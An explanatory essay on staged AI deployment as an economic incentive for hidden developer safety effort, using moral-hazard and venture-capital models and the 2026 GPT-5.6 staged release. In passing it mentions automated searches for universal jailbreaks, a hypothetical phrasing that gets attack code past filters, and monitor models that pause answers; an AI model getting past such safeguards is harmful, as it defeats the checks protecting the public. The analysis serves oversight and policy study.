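# Staged deployment of AI systems when the developer's safety effort is hidden

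## Staged deployment and the developer's hidden safety effort

Staged deployment means releasing an AI system in portions, with a check between each portion and the next. The first portion might go to a few dozen companies, be a smaller version of the model, or run only on the developer's own servers. If the check goes well, the developer widens access. Companies release software this way to catch faults early. For AI systems that could help someone break into a network or build a weapon, staging may also make the developer take more care over the earlier portions, because it stands to lose the later ones. Whether it does depends on what the checkers can see, and they usually see little of the developer's safety work.

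OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in two stages in the summer of 2026. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cyber security and science policy had asked the company to start with a small set of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the limited preview the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reported that about 20 partners got access and that the government approved each one; OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the US Department of Commerce, then ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*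 (Stan, 2026) called it the first US frontier model to clear a government access process.

OpenAI chose the safeguards and how long to test them. Officials asked for the small first stage, and the Center did the testing in between. Accounts conflict on whether the administration approved the second stage. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it had given a green light, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", because an executive order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing of AI models. The decision was therefore formally OpenAI's. But in the same month the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two models made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which in effect forced them off the market, so OpenAI had reason to treat a request as more than voluntary.

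A tranche, or stage, is a portion of deployment, access or money that is granted separately. At the review between two stages, the reviewer decides whether to grant the next stage, delay it, make it smaller or refuse it. The reviewer can be a regulator, an investor, a board or the developer's own safety body. The developer is the company that builds the system and decides how much safety effort to put into it. Safety effort is costly work that makes harm less likely, such as testing, safeguards and monitoring. For GPT-5.6, the first tranche was the preview and the second was general release. The reviewer was legally OpenAI, but in practice it was OpenAI together with the government.

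### What can come in stages

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the AI releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. The most restrictive is the fully closed system, which nobody outside the company can use. Next are staged release, hosted access, where people use the model through the developer's website, and access through a programming interface, which lets other software query the model and sometimes adapt it. With downloadable access, users receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. At the most open level, everything is available, including the training data. Staged release is a slightly odd fit for this list, since it describes a move between levels of access rather than a single level. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for example, began as a hosted service and moved to a programming interface seven months later.

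A developer can also release a model in stages by size, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. More often now, developers start with a limited number of users and add more over time. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write safety standards, describes a release that starts with a few selected businesses, so that the developer can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption if a fault appears. It separately lists the staged release of weights, in which trusted partners or the public first use the model through an interface, and the developer releases the weights once it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk. A developer can also stage the permitted uses, with a contract that confines the model to the purposes and settings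 for which the developer tested it and a later contract that widens them.

These kinds of staging differ in whether anyone can undo them. A company can quickly cut off a hosted customer, but it cannot recall weights that people have copied, so its last effective review is the one before it releases the weights. A stage can also begin without any review. Stability AI meant to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

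Staging can begin before a system exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led alliance of states and companies in which each new computing cluster and each large training run would be a separate funding decision, made every one to two years if the previous step succeeded. The proposal is modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, which paid for its particle accelerators one at a time. Refusing funding prevents the system from being built, whereas refusing release leaves a finished model inside the company.

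Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, so the first public stage may be the second or third stage of deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, notes that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about public releases.

Some staged releases have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI planned a very fast version of GPT-5.6 for July and limited it at first to certain customers because the company was short of computing capacity.

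### Moral hazard and private information

Moral hazard is the tendency to take too little care when nobody can observe the care and others bear part of the harm. The term is commonly used in insurance. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, defines it in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* as the weaker incentive to be careful once the insurer carries the risk. The same thing can happen to a developer without insurance, because most of the people a bad release would hurt are strangers to the company.

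The economist Bengt Holmström gave the problem its standard form for teams in 1982. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) restates it for AI programs that work together, and the same inequalities fit a company. Let Y be the total benefit to everyone, e the effort of one party and c(e) what that effort costs. A little more effort is worth making for society when

∂Y/∂e > c′(e),

that is, when the extra benefit exceeds the extra cost. A party that receives only a share α of the benefit makes a different comparison, and will not bother when

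α · ∂Y/∂e < c′(e).

Suppose, using invented figures, that two more months of testing would cost a developer $10 million and reduce the expected harm from its model by $50 million, a tenth of which would have fallen on the developer. Society would gain five times what the testing costs, but the developer would save only $5 million, half the cost, so it launches without the extra testing. Limited liability reduces the developer's share further when the possible harm is very large, because the developer cannot be made to pay more than it owns or more than the law's cap.

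If the reviewer could watch the developer's work, it could simply order the two months of testing and check that they took place. Trout distinguishes how much of a risky activity someone does from how carefully they do it, for example miles driven from caution per mile, and observes that insurers find the caution harder to assess. Similarly, a reviewer of AI systems can count the users in a stage much more easily than it can judge how careful the developer has been.

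The developer's share is rarely zero, because customers want safe products too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that sells access to its AI model to other businesses. Those businesses bear costs when the model misbehaves, so they will pay more for a safer one. In the paper's analysis, competition among them generally raises the seller's spending on safety, and audits and fines raise it further but reduce profits. The market incentive depends on customers bearing the costs, though. A hospital whose network goes down in an AI-assisted attack may have bought nothing from the seller or its customers, and its losses affect the price only if somebody can make one of them pay. Trout makes a similar distinction for insurance. He sees much less for insurers to correct when a product harms its own users, since the market already disciplines the maker, and more when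 a catastrophe harms outsiders.

Private information, meaning what the developer knows about its system's risks and the reviewer does not, is a separate problem. Suppose a company's testers discover, a week before a review, that phrasing a request a certain way gets working attack code past the filters, and the company keeps the finding in an internal document. The company did the test but withheld the result. By contrast, a company that stops testing after two weeks instead of eight to meet a launch date has taken too little care, which is moral hazard, but it may know hardly more about its model than the reviewer does.

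A rule aimed at one of these problems can worsen the other. If the reviewer demands every test result and delays the next stage after each bad one, a developer can avoid delays by running fewer tests.

### Why safety effort is hard to observe

Companies publish figures about their safety work. OpenAI reported using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to run automated searches for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. That is about a thousand chips running for a month. If true, the figure indicates that the search was expensive, but an outsider cannot tell from it how hard the company searched, which attacks the search left out, or what the company did about the ones it found.

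The quality of safeguards is no easier to judge. GPT-5.6's protections include safety training, filters that can pause an answer while a larger model reads the conversation, and checks on the customer's account. The arrangement varies from model to model. An outside tester who fails to break through in a week learns little about what a patient attacker could do in a year. OpenAI concedes that no evaluation covers every product configuration, multi-step attack and real workflow.

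*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. Most of the companies published evaluations of their main models, but they often explained little about their methods and gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let third parties test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which makes a good score hard to interpret. The average fell to 40 points out of 100 from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may be due to stricter scoring, since 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had tightened others. The index also measures disclosure, and a company can be careful without disclosing much. Still, IBM scored 95, which suggests that at least some of the other companies could have disclosed more and chose not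 to.

A stage without an accident is weak evidence of a developer's safety effort, because the AI harms that worry regulators most are rare and a stage may last only a month. If accidents were common, results would eventually reveal effort, as a dirty restaurant kitchen makes people ill within weeks. Suppose a careless developer has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident during a stage, a careful one has a 0.5 per cent chance, and the reviewer initially thinks either type equally likely. After a stage with no accident, the reviewer's estimate that the developer is careful should rise from 50 per cent to only 50.4 per cent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that history offers little data on severe and improbable harms, so analysts may have to rely on expert judgement, whose limits in this field nobody has explored well. Harm can also come after the reviewer has approved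 every stage, and Solaiman adds that people may struggle to trace it to a particular system.

A reviewer with inside access can learn more about a developer's safety effort than the public can. It can read logs, interview staff, or run its own tests, as the Center did with GPT-5.6. The 2026 review leaves open how to give assessors such deep access without leaking trade secrets or dangerous capabilities. Tests of the finished model also measure the model rather than the effort behind it, so a developer that cut corners and got lucky can pass.

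### Learning, preparation and incentive

People defend staging for three reasons, often without distinguishing between them. One is that a small release lets the developer learn how a system behaves with real users while any damage is still contained. OpenAI described its preview mainly as a test of whether the safeguards would stop misuse without hindering ordinary work.

Staged deployment also gives people time to prepare. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, the people who maintain that software can use an early stage to repair it, which was the aim of Anthropic's Project Glasswing in 2026. This benefit depends heavily on who is in the first group. OpenAI complained that the government's process for GPT-5.6 kept the model from cyber defenders who needed it.

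The remaining reason for staging is that it can give the developer an incentive to be careful. The developer expects to gain something from the stages still to come, which is called its continuation value, and carelessness puts that gain at risk if it makes a refusal more likely. Staging works as an incentive only when the expected loss is large enough that the developer is better off being careful than careless, a condition economists call the incentive constraint.

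A scheme can do well on one of these counts and fail on another. Imagine a company that releases a coding model to a thousand customers on 1 March and to everyone on 1 June. During those three months, the company watches for misuse and fixes what it finds, and software firms among the first customers use the model to patch their own products. The scheme does well on learning and preparation. But the full release happens on 1 June however much testing the company did in February, so the schedule gives it no reason to test harder before the first release. Now suppose there is no trial period, and an inspector reviews the company's testing records before launch and can block the release. The company has a reason to test, provided the records reflect its effort, but nobody learns from real users before the full release and the software firms get no head start.

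Solaiman's definition of staged release fits the first of these schemes. She describes a release in steps "over a predetermined amount of time", with intervals for monitoring and research. Because the timing is fixed in advance, the next stage cannot be withheld. The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues makes the release of weights conditional, but the condition is the developer's own confidence.

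It is harder to tell whether the prospect of refusal or delay affected OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6. On the first day of the preview, OpenAI said it planned general release within weeks, which suggests that it did not expect a refusal. A longer delay would still have cost it sales, and Axios reported that the commerce secretary wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. That prospect may have made OpenAI test more than it otherwise would have, but nobody outside the company can tell. The incentive also depends on commitment, which is the reviewer's ability to carry out a refusal it announced earlier even when granting the stage has become more attractive. With GPT-5.6, the White House said that OpenAI did not need permission.

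## How withholding the next stage rewards hidden effort

A reviewer who cannot see a developer's safety effort can still reward it by granting the next stage of deployment after a good review and withholding it after a bad one. If the developer wants the next stage and its effort makes a good review more likely, it will take care.

Employers rely on a similar arrangement. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, asked why workers make an effort when the boss cannot watch them all day. In their model the employer sometimes catches a worker who shirks, and fires anyone it catches. Let q be the chance of catching a shirker in a short period and e the cost of making an effort over the same period. A worker makes the effort if

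q · (value of having the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ e.

The threat of firing deters shirking only if the job is better than what the worker could get after losing it. If a fired worker could find an equally good job the next morning, everyone would shirk, however closely the employer watched.

### The incentive constraint

In staged deployment, the next stage takes the place of the job. Let c be the cost of the safety effort and V the continuation value, measured from the start of the next stage. The discount factor δ, slightly below one, converts money earned in the next stage into today's money. Let p₁ be the probability that the reviewer grants the next stage if the developer makes the effort, and p₀ the probability if it does not.

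A developer that makes the effort expects p₁δV − c from the future, and one that does not expects p₀δV. If its earnings from the current stage are the same either way, they drop out of the comparison, and effort pays when

(p₁ − p₀) · δ · V ≥ c.

This is the incentive constraint. Only the difference between the probabilities of passing with and without safety effort matters, so a reviewer who passes everyone or no one gives the developer no incentive. If OpenAI took the general release of GPT-5.6 for granted, both probabilities were close to one. The size of the difference depends mostly on what evidence the reviewer asks for, which a later section discusses.

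A refused developer usually has something left. It can fix the model and apply again, sell it in another country or use it internally. If these alternatives are worth R, the constraint becomes

(p₁ − p₀) · δ · (V − R) ≥ c.

The same inequality appears in textbook treatments of moral hazard. *AI Alignment as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Heller 2026), a tutorial that treats the AI system rather than its developer as the agent, gives an example in which the agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time with effort and 30 per cent without. Effort reduces the agent's satisfaction by one unit. To motivate effort, the reward for success must be worth at least two units more to the agent than the reward for failure, because effort raises the chance of success by only 50 percentage points. The tutorial also assumes limited liability, so the agent's pay cannot fall below zero. This limits how much of the gap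 can come from punishment, and the rest has to come from reward. The next stage is a convenient reward for a regulator to offer, since it can be worth a great deal to the developer and costs the regulator no money.

### A worked example

Consider an illustrative case with invented figures. Safety effort costs a developer $20 million. The next stage is worth $200 million to it, and the discount factor is 0.95, partly because the model will be a little out of date by the time the stage begins. A careful developer passes the review with probability 0.9 and a careless one with probability 0.6. The developer's gain from making the effort is

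(0.9 − 0.6) × 0.95 × $200 million = $57 million.

This is nearly three times what the effort costs, so the developer makes it.

If the review is worse at telling careful developers from careless ones, so that their probabilities of passing differ by only 0.08, the gain from being careful falls to $15.2 million. That is less than the $20 million cost, so the developer doesn't make the effort. The break-even difference is 20 ÷ 190, or about 0.105. A fairly crude review can therefore be enough when the next stage is very valuable. In the earlier example, a careless developer passes more often than not but still has a good reason to be careful.

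The result is much more sensitive to what happens after a refusal. If a refused developer gets the same stage one period later, it loses only 5 per cent of $190 million, or $9.5 million. With the original probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the gain from effort drops to about $2.9 million, far below the cost. A short delay may give the reviewer time to learn more, but it is a weak punishment unless delay is expensive, for example because a rival's model is about to take the customers.

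### Compared with a single full release

Without stages, only legal liability and the market give a developer a reason to be careful. Suppose it releases the same model to everyone at once. The $20 million of effort would reduce the chance of a disaster by 0.02, the disaster would cause $5 billion of harm, and the developer's liability is capped at $500 million. The effort is worth $100 million to society (0.02 × $5 billion) but only $10 million to the developer (0.02 × $500 million). The developer does not make the effort because it costs twice what the developer would gain.

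If nothing limited the developer's liability, hidden effort would be a much smaller problem. *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) studies a user who hires a developer and cannot observe its effort to make the system behave ethically. The user can let the developer keep the whole benefit of the system in return for a fixed payment. The developer then gains from every improvement what the user would have gained, so it chooses the same effort as if the user were watching. This requires a developer that is indifferent to risk and can absorb any loss. In the example above, such a developer would face the full $5 billion loss and would readily spend $20 million to avoid a 2 per cent chance of it.

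The liability cap doesn't limit the $57 million incentive from staging, because the developer gives up future income rather than paying out money it may not have. The incentives from staging and liability can also add up. With the weaker review, the next stage gives the developer a $15.2 million incentive to make the effort. If the effort also saves it the full $10 million in expected liability, the total is $25.2 million, which is enough to make the effort worthwhile, although neither incentive would be enough alone. The total could be lower, though, because a small first stage may expose the developer to less liability than a full release.

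The staging incentive depends on how profitable the next stage is, not directly on how much harm the model could do. It would be $57 million whether the disaster cost $5 billion or $500 billion. If the safety effort cost $80 million instead of $20 million, it would still be worth making for society, but this developer would refuse. Staging therefore gives little incentive to the developer of a very dangerous model with a small market.

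A developer could instead deposit money that it forfeits if the reviewer finds it was careless. Shapiro and Stiglitz considered such performance bonds for workers and noted that workers may not have enough money for a large enough bond. They also noted that an employer that keeps the forfeited money has a reason to accuse honest workers of shirking, and outsiders cannot easily check the accusation. A wage that rises with seniority has the same weakness, because the employer can save money by firing people just before the rise. A regulator that refuses to allow the next stage does not usually gain what the developer loses, so refusal is less open to this abuse than a bond. This is less true when the reviewer is an investor who could profit from refusing, for instance by buying a larger share of the company cheaply.

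There is some field evidence that people respond to incentives like these when nobody can see their effort. In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) studied 58,000 loan offers sent by post, randomly varying the interest rate in the offer, the rate in the actual contract, and the rate on future loans for borrowers who stayed in good standing. Borrowers learned about the contract rate and the reward for good standing only after agreeing to the initial offer, so these could not affect who applied. The experiment found strong evidence of moral hazard and weaker evidence of private information, and a rough calculation attributed 7 to 16 per cent of defaults to the two together. The lender was a South African company that typically charged 200 per cent a year (Karlan and Zinman, 2009). A lender can see within months whether a customer has repaid, but a reviewer of AI systems has no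 such clear result to act on. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that hidden effort responds to incentives than it is for staged deployment as a whole.

### After the last stage

Once the developer passes the final review, V in the incentive constraint is zero, so the review system gives the developer no further reason to spend money on safety. Some of its earlier work will still protect people, such as a filter that it built before the review and that keeps running afterwards. Other work has to continue, such as watching for misuse and repairing the filter when someone finds a way around it. The developer has the least reason to do this work after the final review, when the model has the most users.

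A reviewer who expects carelessness after the last stage might refuse to grant that stage. The stage before would then become the last, the same reasoning would apply to it, and the scheme could unravel back to the beginning. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, prove a version of this. In their model, a principal repeatedly decides how much to entrust to an agent, who can cooperate or betray. Suppose there were a last period in which every remaining agent betrayed. The principal would be certain of a loss in that period and would entrust nothing. Agents who had been waiting to betray then would have nothing to gain by waiting, so they would have betrayed earlier. Any relationship that involves some trust must therefore have no last period, at least with the agents who never betray.

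The unravelling is less certain for an AI developer. A developer that cuts its monitoring budget may never cause an accident, and wide access may benefit the public enough that the reviewer grants the last stage anyway. The developer then still has an incentive to take care in the earlier stages, but the reviewer has knowingly accepted less care in the largest one.

The usual remedy is to make permission revocable, so that the developer always has something to lose. Suppose a model has $100 million of profit ahead of it, and a careless developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing permission, while a careful one keeps it. Care is then worth about $10 million a year to the developer. When the model is old and has only $20 million of profit left, the same risk makes care worth only about $2 million. Shapiro and Stiglitz found the same pattern among workers: the likelier a worker is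 to leave for other reasons, the more the employer has to pay to prevent shirking, because a worker who expects to leave soon has less to lose by being fired.

A reviewer can restore a developer's incentive to look after its old model by considering how well it has done so before approving the next one. Neglecting the old model then puts the next approval at risk. This works for a company that expects to keep releasing models, but much less well for one that is about to run out of money. Revoking approval of a model is also no use once its weights are public.

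### Wrongful refusals and delay

In the worked example, the reviewer refuses a careful developer one time in ten. This costs the developer an expected $19 million, and its customers lose an acceptably safe product.

If the incentive works perfectly, every developer takes care, so the tenth that the reviewer still refuses are all careful developers. Yet if the reviewer stopped refusing, a careless developer would pass as easily as a careful one and the incentive would disappear. Commitment is difficult, as a later section explains, because a reviewer who is confident that the threat has worked can see little point in carrying it out.

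The reviewer can reduce wrongful refusals by being only as strict as it must be to make effort worthwhile. Suppose an easier review passes careful developers with probability 0.97 and careless ones with probability 0.85. The difference of 0.12 makes effort worth $22.8 million to the developer, which still exceeds its $20 million cost, and the share of careful developers refused falls from 10 per cent to 3. But the margin is now thin, and the developer would stop making the effort if it cost $25 million. More careless models would also get through if some developers ignored the incentive. A better test, which passes more careful developers and fewer careless ones, avoids this trade-off but costs money.

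A developer can also fail a review because of something a rival did. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, examined investors who commit to stop funding a firm if it performs poorly. The threat makes managers work harder, but it also gives competitors a reason to hurt the firm's performance, since this may drive it out of the market. The best contract in their analysis is therefore more forgiving than it would be if competitors could not interfere. In staged deployment, a competitor might pay people to attack a rival's preview and publicise whatever they find. This would be useful if the faults were real and serious, but harmful if the reviewer counted embarrassing headlines as evidence of carelessness.

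Waiting has a cost even when the review goes well. Suppose the model in the example will be useful for 12 months before a better one replaces it, and users would gain $20 million a month from general access. A two-month first stage with only a few customers costs the remaining users almost $40 million. The other ten months are worth $200 million to them, so a one-in-ten chance of wrongful refusal costs them an expected $20 million more. The developer loses $10 million from waiting and an expected $19 million from the chance of refusal. These costs total about $89 million.

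The effort that staging produces is worth $100 million to society and costs $20 million, a net gain of $80 million. With these figures, staging costs slightly more than that gain. It could still be a good idea, because this calculation leaves out the value of learning, preparation and contained damage. With a one-month first stage or a more dangerous model, the effect on effort might justify the delay by itself.

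### How many stages

Splitting the same deployment into more stages doesn't necessarily strengthen the incentive, because it divides the reward as well as adding reviews. Suppose the $200 million next stage becomes ten stages worth $20 million each, with a review before each one. The developer has to make a new $20 million effort for every review, perhaps because each stage adds a new use that needs its own testing. The pass probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.6, a refusal ends the deployment, and for simplicity there is no discounting.

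At the last review, effort raises the chance of winning $20 million by 0.3, so it is worth $6 million. That is less than effort costs, so the developer makes none and has a 0.6 chance of passing, which is worth $12 million. At the second-to-last review, passing is worth $20 million plus this $12 million, and effort is worth 0.3 × $32 million = $9.6 million, which is still too little. One review earlier, passing is worth $39.2 million and effort is worth just under $12 million. However many stages the reviewer adds, passing is never worth more than $50 million, and effort is never worth more than $15 million. The developer is therefore careless at all ten reviews, though it would have been careful at a single review that decided the whole $200 million.

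Small stages encourage effort more reliably when the cost of that effort shrinks along with the stage. If each review required only $2 million of new work, the developer would be careful at every one, because even the last gives it a $6 million incentive. Small stages therefore suit safety work that grows with the number of users, such as answering reports of misuse, but not expensive one-off work, such as a full set of dangerous-capability tests, unless the reviewer requires that work before a stage with a large reward.

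The reviewer could save most of the deployment for the final stage, so that the developer has a lot to lose at every review, which strengthens the incentive to spend on safety. But most of the deployment then happens after the last review, when that incentive is gone unless the reviewer can revoke permission. A good design might put the expensive one-off testing before the large final stage and rely on the threat of revocation to sustain the monitoring that follows.

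### Starting small

So far every developer has had the same figures. In reality, some developers expect to be in business for decades while others would take a quick profit, and the reviewer may not know which kind it faces. Economists have studied this situation in models of relationships in which two parties start with little at stake and raise the stakes if all goes well.

*Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) modelled two partners who are unsure of each other's motives. They decide together how much to put at stake, and each can cooperate or betray over time. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) found that trustworthy partners can build lasting cooperation this way however pessimistic they are about each other at first. Hua and Watson's model is closer to the relationship between a reviewer and a developer, because only one side has private information. In each period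 the principal chooses a level of trust between zero and one. If the agent cooperates, both earn an amount in proportion to that level. If the agent betrays, the relationship ends, the principal takes a loss, and the agent collects x times the level of trust. Only the agent knows x, which measures how tempting betrayal is.

Hua and Watson give an example in which full cooperation earns each side 1 per period and the discount factor is about 0.905. Cooperating at full trust forever is then worth about 10.5. An agent whose x is lower than this can remain trustworthy forever. An agent with a higher x will betray at some point, and the principal wants that to happen while little is at stake.

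The principal cannot simply run a short trial and then hand over everything, because a bad agent would behave well during the trial and betray afterwards. To make a bad agent betray now rather than next period, the principal has to raise the stakes slowly. In Hua and Watson's equations, an agent is indifferent between betraying now and betraying next period when the level of trust grows by a factor of

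(x − 1) / (0.905 · x).

For the most tempted agent in the example, with x = 30, this allows the stakes to grow by about 6.8 per cent per period. For the least tempted of the bad agents, with x of about 11.5, it allows only 0.9 per cent, so the stakes take about 76 periods to double. Because the most tempted agents betray first, the remaining bad agents become harder to tell from good ones, and the principal has to raise the stakes more slowly.

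By this standard, real releases can widen abruptly. GPT-5.6 went from about 20 partners to the general public in 13 days. A developer that planned to cut corners on monitoring would have had good reason to monitor properly during such a short preview and start cutting corners afterwards. The preview could still have exposed faults in the safeguards, but it was too short to reveal much about how a company behaves when it has more to gain.

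Starting small matters most when the reviewer has little reason to trust the developer. Hua and Watson show that if the principal can choose only full trust or none, and good agents are rare enough, no trust is possible. Allowing intermediate levels of trust makes cooperation possible whatever the share of good agents. A small first release may therefore be the only acceptable alternative to a ban when a regulator faces an unknown company.

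The pace also depends on whether the principal can keep to a plan. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, every bad agent betrays in the first period. Anyone who cooperates in that period must be good, so the principal would like to skip straight to full trust. But if bad agents expected this, they would cooperate in the first period too, and the principal could no longer tell them apart from good ones. In Watson's 2002 paper, good and bad partners separate quickly under the best arrangements. Separation takes longer in his 1999 paper, which allows for renegotiation. A reviewer who announces a slow rollout and then speeds up after a good first month may learn less from that month than it thinks.

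Laboratory experiments suggest that people understand at least part of this logic. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, had pairs of people play a prisoners' dilemma twice. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Players could choose how to divide the stakes between the two rounds, and they used a small first round to achieve cooperation. Making the second round larger than the first helped, as long as it was not too much larger. Hua and Watson also describe an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which the experimenters set the stakes, and groups whose stakes began low and rose gradually cooperated more.

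The players in these experiments could see whether the others had cooperated, and the principal in Hua and Watson's model learns of a betrayal at once because the betrayal ends the relationship. But a developer that skips half its testing may go unnoticed for years. Raising access slowly will separate careful developers from careless ones only if carelessness has a reasonable chance of being detected during each stage, for example through inspections or attempted attacks on the safeguards. Otherwise, careless developers will advance at the same pace as careful ones.

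## Funding in stages: venture capital and AI companies

Investors released money in stages long before developers released AI models that way. A venture capital firm buys a share in a young company, often one with no revenue and little that a bank would accept as security. The firm usually pays for one period of work, looks at the result and then decides whether to pay again. The investor acts as the reviewer and releases tranches of money, and the founder's effort is hidden, as the developer's safety effort is in staged deployment.

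Economists explain staged funding in several ways, depending on what they think the founder might do wrong. She might demand new terms once the investor has paid, or spend the money on something else. Both would harm the investor, but when an AI company neglects safety, many of the victims may be people who never had a contract with it.

### A founder who reopens the deal

Neher (1999), in *Staged Financing*, explains why an investor may refuse to fund a profitable venture all at once: the founder cannot commit to not renegotiating later. As a hypothetical example, suppose a project needs $10 million and will be worth $20 million when it is finished. The investor pays the whole $10 million for a 60 per cent share. The founder then threatens to leave unless the investor accepts 10 per cent. The half-built product is worth almost nothing without her, so the investor is better off accepting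 a $2 million claim than refusing. An investor who foresees this will not invest.

Now suppose the investor starts with only $2 million. If the founder reopens the deal, she still needs the other $8 million, and the investor will not pay it for a claim worth less than $8 million. The most the investor can lose in the renegotiation is therefore the first $2 million. As the founder works, the money turns into equipment, patents and a prototype, which the investor could sell or use to finish the project with somebody else if she left. In Neher's model, the early rounds create this collateral, which supports the later rounds.

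None of this requires hidden effort, since an investor who could watch everything the founder does would still want stages. The nearest equivalent in AI is a regulator who has already let a model into wide use. Once hospitals and banks depend on the model, its developer can ask for looser conditions and may well get them. A small first stage limits how much people depend on the model before the regulator has settled the terms. That protects the regulator's bargaining position, but it does not show whether the developer tested the model properly.

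### A founder who spends the money elsewhere

Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning*, do include hidden behaviour. In their model a project is either good or bad, and at first nobody knows which. If it is good, each period of work has a chance p of success, which pays a prize R. A bad project never succeeds. A period of work costs c · p, so a higher chance of success costs proportionally more. Let α be the probability that the project is good, as the investor and the founder see it. Every period without success makes them more pessimistic, and Bayes' rule lowers α to

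α′ = α(1 − p) / (1 − αp).

Another period is worth funding as long as its expected prize, αpR, is at least its cost, cp, so the project should continue while α ≥ c/R.

The investor, however, cannot see whether the founder puts the money into the project or keeps it. The founder will invest it only if her expected share of the prize is worth at least the cp she could keep. The investor also needs an expected return of cp. If they sign a new contract every period, the expected prize must cover both amounts, so funding stops once α falls below 2c/R. That is twice the efficient cut-off, so the investor stops funding too early.

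Suppose a month of work costs $1 million and has a 10 per cent chance of success if the project is good. The prize is $100 million, and both sides initially think the project is as likely to be good as bad. It is then efficient to stop once the probability that the project is good falls to 10 per cent, which would happen after 21 months without success. With monthly contracts the cut-off is 20 per cent, and funding ends after 14 months at the latest, when the project still has almost a 19 per cent chance of being good.

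A long-term contract helps because the investor can take a larger share of the prize if success comes early, in return for accepting expected losses in later months. But a founder who is sure of next month's money can keep this month's instead of spending it on the project, and try again later. This also gives her an information advantage. She knows that no work was done, so she learns nothing about the project from the lack of success, while the investor counts it as bad news. The longer the investor commits to funding her, the more this option to delay is worth, and the larger the share of the prize she must receive to work now. That share can grow so large that even the best long-term contract ends too soon.

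In this basic model, it makes no difference whether the money arrives all at once or in stages, because the founder's share of the prize already gives her a reason to work. Staging becomes the best arrangement when the project produces intermediate results. If the next payment depends on a working prototype, putting off the work also delays the payment. Bergemann and Hege sketch this as an extension of the model and expect investors to monitor most closely just before the next financing stage.

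### What venture contracts actually require

Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, tested whether investors monitor companies more closely when they have more reason to worry. In a random sample of 794 venture-backed firms, investors monitored more frequently in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending and higher market values relative to book value. Investors have more reason to worry in such industries because a founder's choices are hard to judge and a failed company leaves little to sell.

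Gompers's data show where investors check more often, and the pattern fits the theory, but the data don't show whether founders worked harder as a result. Research projects are also more uncertain, so an investor would want to check often even on a perfectly honest founder, to learn whether to continue.

People often overstate how far these contracts tie payment to results. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, examined the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies, mostly between 1996 and early 1999. Only 14.6 per cent of the financings, and 20.4 per cent of first rounds, made the release of promised money conditional. Nearly 73 per cent contained some kind of contingency, and Wang and Wang (2007), in *Convertibles and Milestones in Staged Financing*, cite this figure as evidence that later instalments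 generally depend on the company reaching milestones. But it covers conditions on any right in the contract, including votes, board seats and the founder's shares, and the most common condition is that the founder stays with the company.

The conditions on payment were mostly actions the company had to take. In 8.9 per cent of financings, investors paid after the company had taken a specific step, such as hiring a chief executive or getting its board to approve a new business plan. Financial results triggered payment in 4.2 per cent and other results, such as completed clinical tests or an approved patent, in 3.3 per cent. Investors promised a median of $4.5 million and paid a median of $3.6 million at signing. A few held back much more, and in two financings they paid only 5 per cent at the start.

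Most staging therefore happens between financing rounds. The 119 companies went through 358 rounds, about three each, and in every new round the two sides negotiated the price and terms again. The founder knows she will need more money, but nobody has promised it to her or told her exactly what she must do to get it.

These investors can also respond to bad news by taking more control of the company instead of refusing it money. In 18 per cent of the financings, control of the shareholder vote could change hands depending on how the company did. One contract gave the investors three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a threshold. A reviewer of AI systems might find a similar power useful, since taking over the decision about a release is less drastic than ending the release.

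The 14 firms all had a relationship with Kaplan and Stromberg and were probably better than average, so the sample may not represent the whole industry. It also predates the boom of 1999 and 2000. But it is the right kind of evidence for this question because the researchers read the agreements themselves.

Kaplan and Stromberg found that in volatile and research-heavy industries, founders' shares depended less on explicit targets and more on whether the founder kept her job, which leaves the judgement to the board. They suggest that targets in such industries measure performance poorly and are easy to game. Safety at an AI company is at least as hard to measure with a target.

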